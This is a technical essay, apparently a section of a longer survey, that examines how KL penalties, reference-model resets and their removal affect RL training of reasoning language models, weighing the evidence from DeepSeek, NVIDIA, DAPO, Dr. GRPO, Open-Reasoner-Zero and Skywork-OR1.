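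The KL term was weak too. In the gradient of GRPO's loss, the reward multiplies a sampled token's ∇log π_θ by its advantage, which is typically around 1 in size. The penalty adds −β(1 − r) to that multiplier, where r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. For a token that the policy favours more than the reference model does, this addition is at most 0.001 in size. It matches an advantage of 1 only when the token is about a thousand times less likely under the policy than under the reference model. Because r averages 1 over the policy's own samples, at most one sampled token in a thousand can have a ratio that large. The penalty matters more in groups where every response earns the same reward, because the advantages are then zero and only the penalty acts on the policy.

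*DeepSeek-R1* writes the k3 formula with the probabilities of whole responses, whereas *DeepSeekMath* uses the probabilities of single tokens. The whole-response notation is probably shorthand, because computing k3 on whole responses would produce the enormous gradient spikes that Ou and colleagues saw.

### The reasons DeepSeek gave

Shao and colleagues' only argument for putting the KL penalty in the loss was that it keeps the advantage simple. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* adds a second argument, about response length. PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token and maximises the total reward, so it penalises the KL accumulated over the whole response. According to the supplement, this "may implicitly penalize the length of the response" and so stop responses from growing.

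Suppose the KL averages 0.01 per token and β is 0.001. With the penalty in the reward, a response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.01, and one of 30,000 tokens loses 0.3, which is a lot when a right answer earns 1. GRPO's loss averages the penalty over the tokens of a response, so length alone does not increase it. The loss also ignores a token's effect on later tokens, so a token that continues the response instead of ending it is not penalized for the divergence that follows.

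This is a good argument for a run like R1-Zero's, in which responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. However, extra tokens add to the KL penalty only where the policy and the reference model disagree, and the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective keeps long and short answers with equal reward in the proportions the reference model gave them. KL in reward therefore discourages responses from growing longer than the reference model's, but does not penalise length in general.

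DeepSeek's researchers compared PPO with GRPO on MATH using a 16-billion-parameter model. This did not test the claim directly, because they varied λ, a PPO setting that controls how much the advantage relies on the value model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and almost as well at λ = 1. So the KL penalty in the reward did not obviously hurt PPO's performance, although MATH solutions may be too short for the effect to show.

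The DeepSeek-R1 paper briefly explains that the policy can end up far from its first reference model over thousands of updates, and that the resets were meant to balance exploration against stability. The paper reports no comparison run with a fixed reference, so R1's success shows that training with resets can produce excellent results, but not that the resets were necessary.

### What a reset does to the objective

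A reset makes r equal to 1 for every token, so both k3 and its gradient coefficient, 1 − r, fall to zero. The next update therefore depends only on the reward. The penalty then grows slowly at first, because for small changes in the policy, the KL grows roughly with the square of the change.

A fixed reference model also limits how far the policy that maximises the penalised objective can be from the starting model. That policy must score at least as high on the objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero, so β·KL cannot exceed the gain in average reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL can be at most 1/β. After a reset, this limit applies only to the distance from the new reference model.

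The earlier example of a reference model that is right 20% of the time shows the difference. Here β is 1, much larger than in practice, and the policy reaches its optimum before each reset.

| Period | Accuracy at the end | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.121 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.085 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.018 | 1.452 |

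A training log that records KL from the current reference model would show only the third column. By the fifth period, the policy would appear to have hardly moved.

Lowering β can give the same optimum as replacing the reference model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that k periods at β have the same optimum as one period at β/k. The two rounds of DeepSeekMath had already illustrated this, and the last row of the table shows what a fixed reference model would give at β = 0.2. By the same rule, R1-Zero's 26 periods at β = 0.001 are equivalent to one period at a β of about 0.00004.

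The rule explains very little about R1-Zero, though, because it assumes that every period reaches its optimum. At β = 0.001, the optimum of a single period would multiply the odds of a right answer by e^1000. That is practically perfect accuracy with or without resets, and no real run reaches it. In practice, a lower β and resets constrain training differently. A lower β weakens the penalty from the first update but keeps a faint pull towards the original model throughout. Resets apply the full β to changes within each period, so they limit how fast the policy changes without limiting how far it can eventually move from the original model.

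*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) makes a theoretical case for resetting the reference model periodically instead of keeping it fixed. The argument is about coverage, which roughly means that the policy keeps some probability on the best responses. If the reference is always the base model, a weak penalty lets the policy improve substantially but does not prevent the loss of coverage, while a strong penalty preserves more coverage but holds the policy near the base model. With periodic resets, stylised versions of PPO and GRPO can preserve coverage and still reach the optimum.

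This is plausible because each period's exact optimum preserves the proportions of equally good responses. Actual updates are noisier, though, and if one of several correct methods becomes less likely by chance, the next reset copies its lower probability into the reference model.

### Prolonged training at NVIDIA

DeepSeek reset the reference model on a fixed schedule, whereas Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, reset it manually when validation scores fell or stopped rising. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already fine-tuned on R1's solutions, for about 16,000 GPU-hours on roughly 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. They included a KL term in the loss with β = 0.0001. They also used a higher upper clipping limit and dynamic sampling, which discards prompts that the policy always or never answers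 correctly. Both techniques came from DAPO, another 2025 training recipe.

By then several teams had dropped the penalty, arguing that a policy learning long reasoning has to move away from its starting point. The NVIDIA team thought this applied mainly to base models. Their starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so they saw value in staying close to it, and they found that a small penalty helped with stability and kept the entropy up. Skywork-OR1 was also trained from distilled R1 models, but without the penalty.

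The supporting experiment in *Scaling Up RL* compares four training runs. With plain GRPO and no penalty, entropy fell sharply early on and stayed low. A KL penalty with β = 0.0001, the higher clipping limit and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the fall. The final recipe combined the penalty with the higher clipping limit, but none of the four runs did, so it isn't clear how much the penalty adds once the clipping limit is higher. The experiment also doesn't include a base model, so it can't test the argument about starting points.

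The team also observed that the KL term could dominate the loss as training went on, and that the policy then changed less and less. They addressed this with a hard reset, which replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reinitialises the optimiser state.

The paper's evidence consists of KL curves and validation scores, which cannot settle the first part of this diagnosis. The KL term can easily dominate the value of the loss while the policy is still learning, as in the TRL forum example, but it would have to dominate the gradient to hold the policy back. That looks difficult at β = 0.0001. With right-or-wrong rewards and 16 responses per prompt, every advantage is at least about 0.25 in size once dynamic sampling has removed the uniform groups. The penalty's coefficient reaches 0.25 only for a token that has become about 2,500 times less likely than under the reference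 model. The explanation is still possible, because the gradients from good and bad responses partly cancel, while those from the penalty may add up.

Resetting the optimiser's state may also have contributed to the improvement. The training used AdamW, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. After a burst of large gradients, that average stays high for a while and makes the steps small. Resetting the optimiser discards the average, so the earlier gradients immediately stop shrinking the steps.

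The full schedule had eight runs:

| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, 8,000-token limit | Scores rose, then training became unstable |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Responses suddenly grew, as the model repeated itself and failed to stop |
| 4–5 | Penalty for responses that do not end properly | Responses shortened slightly and gains levelled off |
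| 6–7 | 32 responses per prompt, two hard resets | Scores and lengths rose again |
| 8 | 16,000-token limit, back to 16 responses | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The step from Run 1 to Run 2 is the best evidence for resets here, because the other settings stayed the same. When the team extended Run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, whereas Run 2 kept improving. But the reset changed both the reference model and the optimiser, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Later runs also changed the data, reward rules and group sizes.

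The finished model improved on its starting point by an average of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in code and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, since the original model put its answers in the wrong tags even on simple arithmetic. These results are good evidence that a small model can keep improving through a long run with a KL penalty and resets, but much weaker evidence about how the same run would have gone with β = 0.

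### Resets against a weaker or decaying penalty

Ackermann and colleagues ran a comparison that the large projects did not. They trained four small models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on the preferences of a larger "gold" reward model. The gold model could judge whether the summaries had really improved. The penalty was in the loss, and the resets came every 200 updates. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries.

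| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

They tuned β separately for the two methods, which matters because resets need a larger β. For Pythia 1B, they searched from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference model and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. With the fixed reference model, no constant β performed as well as the resets. They also tried keeping the original reference model and decaying the penalty to β/i in the i-th period, which has the same series of optima as the resets. This did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

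So the optimum cannot explain why resets work better in this task. After about 1,200 updates, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without them at β = 0.06 scored similarly on the reward model used in training, as the rule predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score.

Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is based on where the policy settles. After each reset, the gradient spikes and the reward climbs. Once the reward levels off, both the gradient and the reward model's errors on the policy's current text shrink. They infer that the policy has found a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward, and that reward models are more accurate in such regions. The next reset moves the anchor to that region. A decaying β leaves the anchor at the original model, so nothing keeps the policy in the flat region.

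On this account, continuing to train after the reward stops rising helps, and longer periods between resets of the reference model did give better results, up to 400 updates, the longest period tried. The NVIDIA team instead took a plateau as a sign to reset.

The advantage did not carry over to a second task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for an ordinary KL penalty at 0.5 billion parameters, 27.1% against 27.6% at 1.5 billion, and 49.2% against 52.8% at 3 billion. In three repetitions of the whole procedure with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets scored higher only once. Both methods beat training without any regularisation at all three sizes.

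It is also doubtful how much of this applies to R1-Zero, because the explanation depends on a reward model that is accurate in some regions and wrong in others, and a rule that checks answers is wrong in far fewer. Ackermann and colleagues also trained on mathematics with rule-based rewards, but did not include resets in that comparison.

### Moving references for other purposes

Zhang and colleagues also replace the reference model during training, either after a set number of updates or when a moving average of the token-level KL passes a target. Ziegler and colleagues' controller would raise β at that point to pull the policy back, whereas Zhang and colleagues remove the pull by making the current policy the new reference. They want to limit how far the policy moves in each stretch of training without tying it to its first checkpoint.

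Their ablation does not clearly support updating the reference model, although the method as a whole outperformed GRPO. Qwen3-4B did better with β at 0.0001 than at 0.001. They write that performance "recovers" in a further run without reference updates, with longer responses and much lower entropy. That run does not appear to have failed, but the result is hard to interpret because they give curves without final scores.

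A moving reference can also guard against responses becoming too short. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ for every token of reasoning, where γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer earns 0.90 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 0.61 after 500. This could train the policy to stop at once and lose its ability to reason. To keep each change small, the paper adds a KL penalty to a reference model that it periodically replaces with the current policy.

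With the discount, responses from Ayoub and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B model shrank from 218 tokens to 170 on GSM8K, with accuracy unchanged at 91%. On MATH, they shrank from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy slipped from 64.8% to 64.6%. Ayoub and colleagues chose the β and reset interval that worked best without the discount and used the same values with it, so the figures show the effect of the discount, not of the moving reference.

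A moving reference could only slow a collapse in response length. If responses became 10% shorter in every period between replacements, each change would look modest, but after ten periods responses would be at 35% of their original length. The reward eventually stops the shortening, because a response too short to reach the right answer gets no reward for correctness.

### What a reset stops protecting

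The same reasoning applies to any behaviour that the reward does not score. In the earlier two-token example, the original model gives token B a probability of 0.5, and training has pushed it down to 0.01. With k3 in the loss and the original reference model, the gradient that pulls B back is 0.49, before multiplying by β. Resetting the reference model at this point reduces that gradient to zero. If B then falls further, to 0.001, the gradient is only 0.009, compared with 0.499 without the reset. It also pulls B back towards 0.01 rather than 0.5.

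DeepSeek and NVIDIA both had to correct unwanted behaviour by means other than the KL penalty. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The NVIDIA team penalised responses that failed to end. Resetting the reference model to a policy with one of these faults would have given the reference model the same fault.

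A partial update delays this but does not prevent it. With TRL's default mixture, each new reference model keeps 40% of the previous one, so the original model's share of the weights falls to about 1% after five updates.

Resets are therefore much better suited to keeping updates stable than to limiting forgetting. If distance from the base model predicts what a policy forgets, as *RL's Razor* reports, a run with resets leaves that distance unpenalised and usually unmeasured. The NVIDIA team's benchmarks cover the same five areas as their training data, so their results would not have shown a skill lost outside those areas. Developers who reset the reference model can still keep a copy of the original and occasionally measure the KL from it, which takes one extra pass over a sample of responses and does not restrict the policy.

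## Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, 2025: training without the penalty

Resetting the reference model loosens the KL constraint on the policy, and setting β to zero removes it. In March 2025, three open projects trying to reproduce R1-Zero's results trained without a KL penalty. Only Open-Reasoner-Zero compared training with and without the penalty. The DAPO and Dr. GRPO papers argued for leaving it out but did not test this.

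### Open-Reasoner-Zero's ablation

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models without first fine-tuning them on worked solutions. They used PPO instead of GRPO and trained on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Each batch held 64 responses to each of 128 problems, and they updated the policy once per batch.

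Open-Reasoner-Zero made one update per batch, as in the original GRPO run, so clipping had no effect. The original run still had a KL term to limit how far the policy moved, but Open-Reasoner-Zero's objective had no such limit. Stability had to come from fresh samples, large batches and a small learning rate (10⁻⁶). Hu and colleagues report stable training at four model sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

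Open-Reasoner-Zero's largest model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH500. A DeepSeek model trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base scored 47.0% and 91.6% after about ten times as many training steps. A run without a penalty can therefore match a strong earlier result, but the two projects also used different data and algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

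Hu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the KL penalty in the loss, with it in the reward, and without it. The run without the penalty had the best average accuracy on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its responses lengthened the most. Hu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of penalty slow training, use computation that could go towards improving the reward, and add a setting to tune.

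GRPO's group normalisation can't explain the poor result for KL in the reward, because Open-Reasoner-Zero normalises advantages over the whole batch.

The evidence is still weak because Hu and colleagues show the comparison only as curves, without reporting β, the estimator, final scores or repeated runs. The missing settings matter because a β of 0.1 weights the penalty 1,000 times as heavily as a β of 0.0001, and using k1 in the loss would only have added noise. Curves over a limited number of steps also can't show whether a penalty lowers the policy's eventual accuracy or only slows its improvement.

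A second ablation started from a Llama 3.1 model already trained on examples of long reasoning, and varied KL in the loss together with PPO's λ. The most stable and accurate combination was λ = 1 with no KL loss. Since this model could already reason at length, the result is some evidence against the NVIDIA team's view that removing the penalty mainly suits base models. For KL in the reward, Hu and colleagues mention only "early experiments" in which it significantly affected the model's reasoning. They note that some of their additional ablations used different basic training settings from the main runs.

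Open-Reasoner-Zero did not test for forgetting directly, but two of its benchmarks are relevant. Trained without a penalty, the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 83.3% to 84.9% on MMLU and from 55.1% to 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. It evidently did not lose its general knowledge. However, both tests are multiple-choice and reward the kind of reasoning that the training encouraged. They would not detect a loss of conversational ability or safety training, though a base model has little of either to begin with.

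### DAPO's argument from distance

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) justify removing the KL penalty in one short paragraph. They write that training on human feedback aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model. A model that learns long reasoning can move very far, they argue, so "this restriction is not necessary".

A penalty gets larger as the policy moves further from the reference model, but whether it does any harm depends on β, so the conclusion does not quite follow. The limit derived earlier for fixed reference models gives a rough idea of how much β matters: the KL is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. DAPO gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the gain cannot exceed 2.

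At β = 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, the KL of a whole response can therefore be at most 50. Over 10,000 tokens that is 0.005 per token, enough to shift a 50–50 choice between two tokens to 55–45. At β = 0.001, the value in DeepSeek-R1, the limit is 0.2 per token, enough to shift it to 80–20. The argument against the penalty is strong at β = 0.04 but much weaker at 0.001. It is weaker still for GRPO's usual loss, which averages the penalty over tokens, so the per-token limit does not tighten as responses get longer.

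R1-Zero learned long reasoning with a small KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model, so learning it does not require removing the penalty. The need to move far from the starting model may be a reason to remove the penalty, but it is also a reason to weaken it or update the reference model.

Yu and colleagues ran no ablation of the KL term. Their main table starts with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and adds one technique at a time:

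| Change | AIME 2024 accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise very long responses gradually | 41 |
| Give every token in a group equal weight | 42 |
| Drop problems that the policy always or never solves | 50 |

The table has no separate row for removing the penalty, and the paper does not state whether the 30% baseline included it. If the baseline did include it, the penalty was removed together with another change in the table. Otherwise, removing it explains none of the 20-point improvement.

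The last and largest step, dynamic sampling, does interact with the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues drop groups with identical rewards because, without the penalty, they supply no gradient. With a KL penalty in the loss, these groups still pull the policy towards the reference model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, mentions this pull as a possible source of instability. Dropping the groups therefore removes part of the penalty's effect even when β is above zero.

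DAPO also limited individual updates by clipping the probability ratio between the current policy and π_old to the range 0.8 to 1.28. Clipping can take effect because DAPO makes 16 updates per batch, which lets the policy move away from π_old. DAPO's success without a KL penalty is therefore weak evidence about whether training works with neither a penalty nor effective clipping, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero.

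### Dr. GRPO's argument from the reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argued that the penalty is unnecessary when a rule checks the answers, because its purpose is to keep the policy within the range where a learned reward model is accurate. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

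This is the better of the two arguments because it explains why one purpose of the penalty no longer applies. But it doesn't address the penalty's role in limiting forgetting and the loss of variety. It also assumes a rule-based reward. Some developers who follow the R1-Zero recipe use learned scores, to which the original reason for the penalty still applies.

Liu and colleagues did not test the penalty either. They set β to zero throughout and cite Open-Reasoner-Zero for the claim that this may improve performance. Hugging Face cites the same project for TRL's default of zero. Neither endorsement therefore adds independent evidence to the curves in Open-Reasoner-Zero.

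Another finding in the Dr. GRPO paper suggests why removing the penalty might help some models in particular. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was tested on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning, with only the template (the standard text placed around each question) changed between runs. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with R1's.

A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the same prompt, including the template. If developers trained this model with R1's template, the reference model would solve almost no problems, and the penalty would still keep the policy close to it. Some of the benefit of removing the penalty could therefore come from letting the policy move away from a reference model weakened by a badly matched template. A better template, or a little fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, might achieve the same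 without changing β.

### Three effects on length

Hu and colleagues count longer responses as a benefit of training without the penalty. But three mechanisms can affect response length, and one of them doesn't involve KL.

When the penalty is in the reward, it adds up over the response, as DeepSeek's researchers pointed out. Suppose the policy has reached an answer and can either stop or spend another 2,000 tokens checking it, and the average log-ratio of those tokens is 0.01. At β = 0.01, the check lowers the reward by 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. At β = 0.001, the threshold is two points. PPO with λ = 1, the setting in Open-Reasoner-Zero, applies the whole sum to the earliest tokens. REINFORCE++, a 2025 method without a value model, does the same in the form that Zhang and colleagues give, because each token's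 reward includes the penalties of all the tokens after it. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, so it doesn't reduce the reward for a longer response.

If the reference model writes short answers, the KL penalty discourages longer ones, whether it is in the reward or in the loss. For example, suppose that at a point where a short solution could end, the reference model stops with a probability of 0.9, but the policy has learned to continue with a probability of 0.9. The reverse KL at that position is 1.76, as much as the total for 176 ordinary tokens with a KL of 0.01 each.

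With k3 in the loss, the resulting pull towards stopping is 0.8β. Ignoring the weighting by length, the reward's pull towards continuing is 0.09 times the difference in average advantage between responses that continue and those that stop. At β = 0.04, the two balance when the difference is 0.36, so the penalty could stop the policy from learning a moderately useful habit of checking its work. At β = 0.001, they balance at 0.009, so almost any real benefit would outweigh the penalty.

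The KL penalty can also discourage shorter answers if the reference model has learned to write long solutions, as a model distilled from R1 would have.

The remaining mechanism is GRPO's division by response length, which does not involve the reference model. Each token in a long response carries less weight, so the update discourages the tokens of a long wrong answer less than those of a short one, and encourages the tokens of a short right answer more than those of a long one. A policy that is often wrong can therefore start writing longer responses without reasoning any better.

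Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by response length and by the group's standard deviation, and compared the resulting method, Dr. GRPO, with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. This did not happen under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on the benchmarks. β was zero in both runs, so the KL penalty cannot explain the difference.

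DAPO's equal weighting of tokens addresses the same bias. Yu and colleagues found that it added only one point of accuracy but made the growth in length healthier. DAPO also subtracts a length penalty from the reward, which rises linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. DAPO thus removed the KL penalty, which might have limited length, and added a penalty that affects only very long responses.

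The division by length also makes Open-Reasoner-Zero's result harder to interpret. PPO's formula does not contain it, but Liu and colleagues found it in the PPO code of Open-Reasoner-Zero, TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and SimpleRL-Zero. Hu and colleagues' three runs presumably shared this code, so the division cannot by itself explain why responses grew longest in the run without KL. But a KL penalty may have limited the growth in length that the division causes. If so, part of the extra length in the run without KL came from this bias rather than from better reasoning.

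### Longer translations were not better ones

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) separated length from quality. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models to translate between English and Chinese, asking the model to reason before translating. In one version, the quality reward came from COMETKiwi, a network trained on human judgements of translations. They trained this version of the 7-billion-parameter model three times in all, using β = 0.01 and β = 0.

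Without the penalty, responses became shorter at first, then fluctuated and grew, and the policy explored a wider range of lengths than it did with the penalty. Most of the improvement in the COMETKiwi score came before about step 400, when responses had not yet lengthened much, so the later growth in length can't have caused it.

Another experiment by Feng and colleagues supports this. They trained a version that gave its translation without having to reason first. On English to Chinese, it scored 69.62 on COMETKiwi, against 69.43 for a version that reasoned. This shows that longer responses are not evidence that removing the penalty improved the model. It does not show that length is useless in mathematics, since reasoning at length may be less useful for translating a sentence than for solving a competition problem.

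MT-R1-Zero also falls outside Liu and colleagues' argument, because COMETKiwi is a learned reward model. Feng and colleagues nevertheless set β to zero in their main runs, on the grounds that the penalty restricted length. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model changed on English to Chinese when COMETKiwi was the reward for quality:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
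| COMETKiwi, the reward | 63.38 | 72.07 |
| XCOMET, another learned measure | 69.83 | 79.37 |
| BLEU, word overlap with a human translation | 31.14 | 23.07 |

The rise in XCOMET suggests that the translations improved. BLEU may have fallen only because the model chose different but equally good words, or because it adopted a style that learned measures overrate, which is the problem a KL penalty was originally meant to limit. Feng and colleagues do not report BLEU for the runs with β = 0.01, so we can't tell whether a penalty would have prevented the fall. Adding BLEU to the reward did prevent it, and the model trained on both measures reached 40.97 on BLEU and 69.43 on COMETKiwi.

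### What the reference model costs

Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both mention that not running a reference model saves resources, but neither quantifies the saving. It can be roughly estimated for a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model.

At two bytes per parameter, the reference model's weights take 64 GB. In a common setup, the policy takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB, because training also stores gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and the optimiser's two running averages. Removing the reference model from GRPO saves about 11% of this memory. In PPO, a value model of the same size needs another 512 GB, so the saving is about 6%. The real percentages are lower, since activations and the software that generates responses also use memory. If 64 GPUs share the reference model, removing it frees only 1 GB on each. Developers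 can also move the reference model to ordinary computer memory when it is idle, though this slows training somewhat.

The saving in time is also modest. The reference model reads each finished response only once, which takes about a third of the arithmetic of a training update on the same tokens, because an update also computes gradients. Generating responses usually takes longest. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Aligned Reward* that the first 200 steps of a GRPO run on Qwen3-4B took 48.1 GPU-hours, with 33.0 spent on generation and 15.1 on everything else. If those 15.1 hours were split between the old policy's log-probabilities, the reference model's log-probabilities and the update in proportion to their arithmetic, the reference model accounted for about 3 hours, or 6% of the total.

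This saving is a good reason to remove the penalty if it does nothing useful, but it is too small to justify removing a penalty that prevents a failed run. Not having to tune β may save more, because trying four values takes four runs.

### Small penalties make small differences

Han and colleagues also tested removing the penalty directly, training Qwen3-1.7B with Dr. GRPO's version of the algorithm and three rewards. One scored only correctness, one also favoured short answers, and one added their own "self-aligned" score, which favours answers that depend closely on the question. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and average response length in tokens.

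| Reward | Accuracy, β = 0.001 | Accuracy, β = 0 | Length, β = 0.001 | Length, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.37% | 53.97% | 763 | 779 |
| With preference for short answers | 52.64% | 52.82% | 572 | 634 |
| With self-aligned score | 54.13% | 53.31% | 602 | 560 |

Removing the penalty raised accuracy by 0.60 points with the plain reward and lowered it by 0.82 points with the self-aligned reward. Han and colleagues suggest that each policy moved further towards behaviour that earned a higher reward, which for the self-aligned reward meant shorter answers. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since they report one result per setting and the differences are small. With the plain reward, about two thirds of the gain came from one benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, where accuracy rose from 67.66% to 69.72%. Accuracy on AIME problems fell slightly.

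A large difference would have been surprising, because the penalty was weak. With eight responses per problem and no division by the standard deviation, every advantage in a group with both right and wrong answers is at least 0.125 in size. As in DeepSeek-R1, which used the same β, the penalty changes that advantage by at most 0.001 for a token that the policy has come to favour.

In the earlier comparison at β = 0.5, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty beat one trained with k3 in the loss by 10 points on mathematics. The models and benchmarks differ, but the large effect is consistent with the large penalty. Lowering β from 0.5 to zero should change results a lot, while lowering it from 0.001 to zero should change them very little on benchmarks like these. Removing a strong KL penalty therefore improves reasoning, at least on mathematics with rule-based rewards, but the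 claim is too general if it covers every KL penalty.

### How far the practice has spread

Training without a KL penalty was already common by the spring of 2025. A survey by Zhang and colleagues, written about 100 days after R1's release, gives the objectives of seven new methods from that year, and four of them did without the penalty. DAPO, GPG and VAPO have no KL term. The survey includes a KL term for Dr. GRPO, but Liu and colleagues set its coefficient β to zero. Of the other three methods, REINFORCE++ has a KL penalty in the reward, CPPO has one in the loss, and Kimi k1.5 penalises distance from the old policy, which is closer in purpose to clipping.

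These recipes were attractive to copy because of their benchmark results. Among models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, the survey lists AIME 2024 scores of 60.4% for VAPO, 50.0% for DAPO and 48.1% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's own run. But VAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero both trained without a KL penalty and their scores differ by 12 points, so other choices clearly mattered a great deal. Developers who copy a whole recipe because of its score also copy β = 0, whether or not that setting helped.

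By 2026, β = 0 was TRL's default for GRPO, and Lambert's textbook described KL penalties as less common in training with verifiable rewards. But two 2026 methods discussed earlier, for rubric-based rewards and for more varied responses, still included a penalty, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had corrected the term in late 2025 instead of removing it.

This makes β = 0 a common choice in 2026, but a library default and a textbook's general remark don't show what share of that year's model reports used it. Counting from the formulas in papers would be unreliable. *MT-R1-Zero*, for example, prints the GRPO objective with its KL term and sets β to zero only in the training details. Some developers don't publish such details, as Yu and colleagues complained about OpenAI's o1, and a report that omits β could describe a run with or without a penalty.

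## Skywork-OR1, 2025: the penalty and exploration

Most of the comparisons so far either used a large β or found little difference at a small one. Skywork-OR1 is a family of open reasoning models from 2025. Its developers, however, report that a β of only 0.001 stopped a run from improving. They concluded that the penalty limits exploration, in which the policy produces responses that were previously unlikely.

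### The two-stage ablation

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the Skywork models in stages, with a longer response limit in each stage. To test the penalty, they started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and ran stage 1 with k3 in the loss at β = 0.001. From that checkpoint they ran stage 2 twice, once with the same penalty and once with β = 0. Each stage 2 batch had 16 responses of up to 16,000 tokens to each of 256 problems, and they made two updates per batch. The reference model was still DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

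With the penalty, the KL divergence from the reference model fell quickly towards zero in stage 2, and accuracy on AIME 2024 barely improved after that. The run without the penalty did better, but the report shows the results only as curves, so the size of the gap is unclear. The team then set β to zero in every training stage for the released models. The final 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.2% on AIME 2024, but its data and other settings also differed, so that score does not measure the effect of removing the penalty.

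The policy moved back toward the reference model in stage 2, so it must have moved away from it in stage 1. The same β therefore allowed learning early on and seems to have blocked it later. This is evidence against keeping a fixed reference model through a long run, but not against using a penalty from the start, because the comparison has no run with β = 0 in stage 1. It also has no run that reset the reference model to the stage 1 checkpoint, which might have worked as well as removing the penalty.

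Both stage 2 runs also had an entropy bonus that switched on whenever the policy's entropy fell below 0.2, so removing the KL penalty did not remove all regularisation. The comparison used one model and one schedule, and the result may not carry over to other recipes. In their survey of R1 reproductions, Zhang and colleagues list two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the KL loss and still reported substantial improvements.

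### How so small a coefficient can matter

The result is surprising because a β of 0.001 looks too small to have much effect. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the penalty's effect as often negligible in reasoning tasks, where the coefficient is very small or zero.

One possible explanation is that only the penalty acts on groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. With 16 responses per problem, a policy that is right 90% of the time gets all 16 right in 19% of groups. This rises to 44% of groups at 95% accuracy and 85% at 99%. If a batch contained only such groups, the penalty would supply the whole update (apart from any entropy bonus) and would move the policy back towards the reference model. On problems the policy has learned to solve, this only undoes earlier learning, because the answers needed no correction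 and the reference model solved those problems less often.

A rough calculation suggests this cannot do much harm on a single problem. It treats each response as a choice between right and wrong and assumes the reference model is right 20% of the time. When the policy is almost always right, most groups have no wrong answer, and a few have one. In a group with one wrong answer out of 16, the reward's pull on the logit for a right answer is 0.242, while the penalty's opposing pull is 0.0008. Even if the penalty acts on every group, the two balance only when the policy is wrong about 0.02% of the time.

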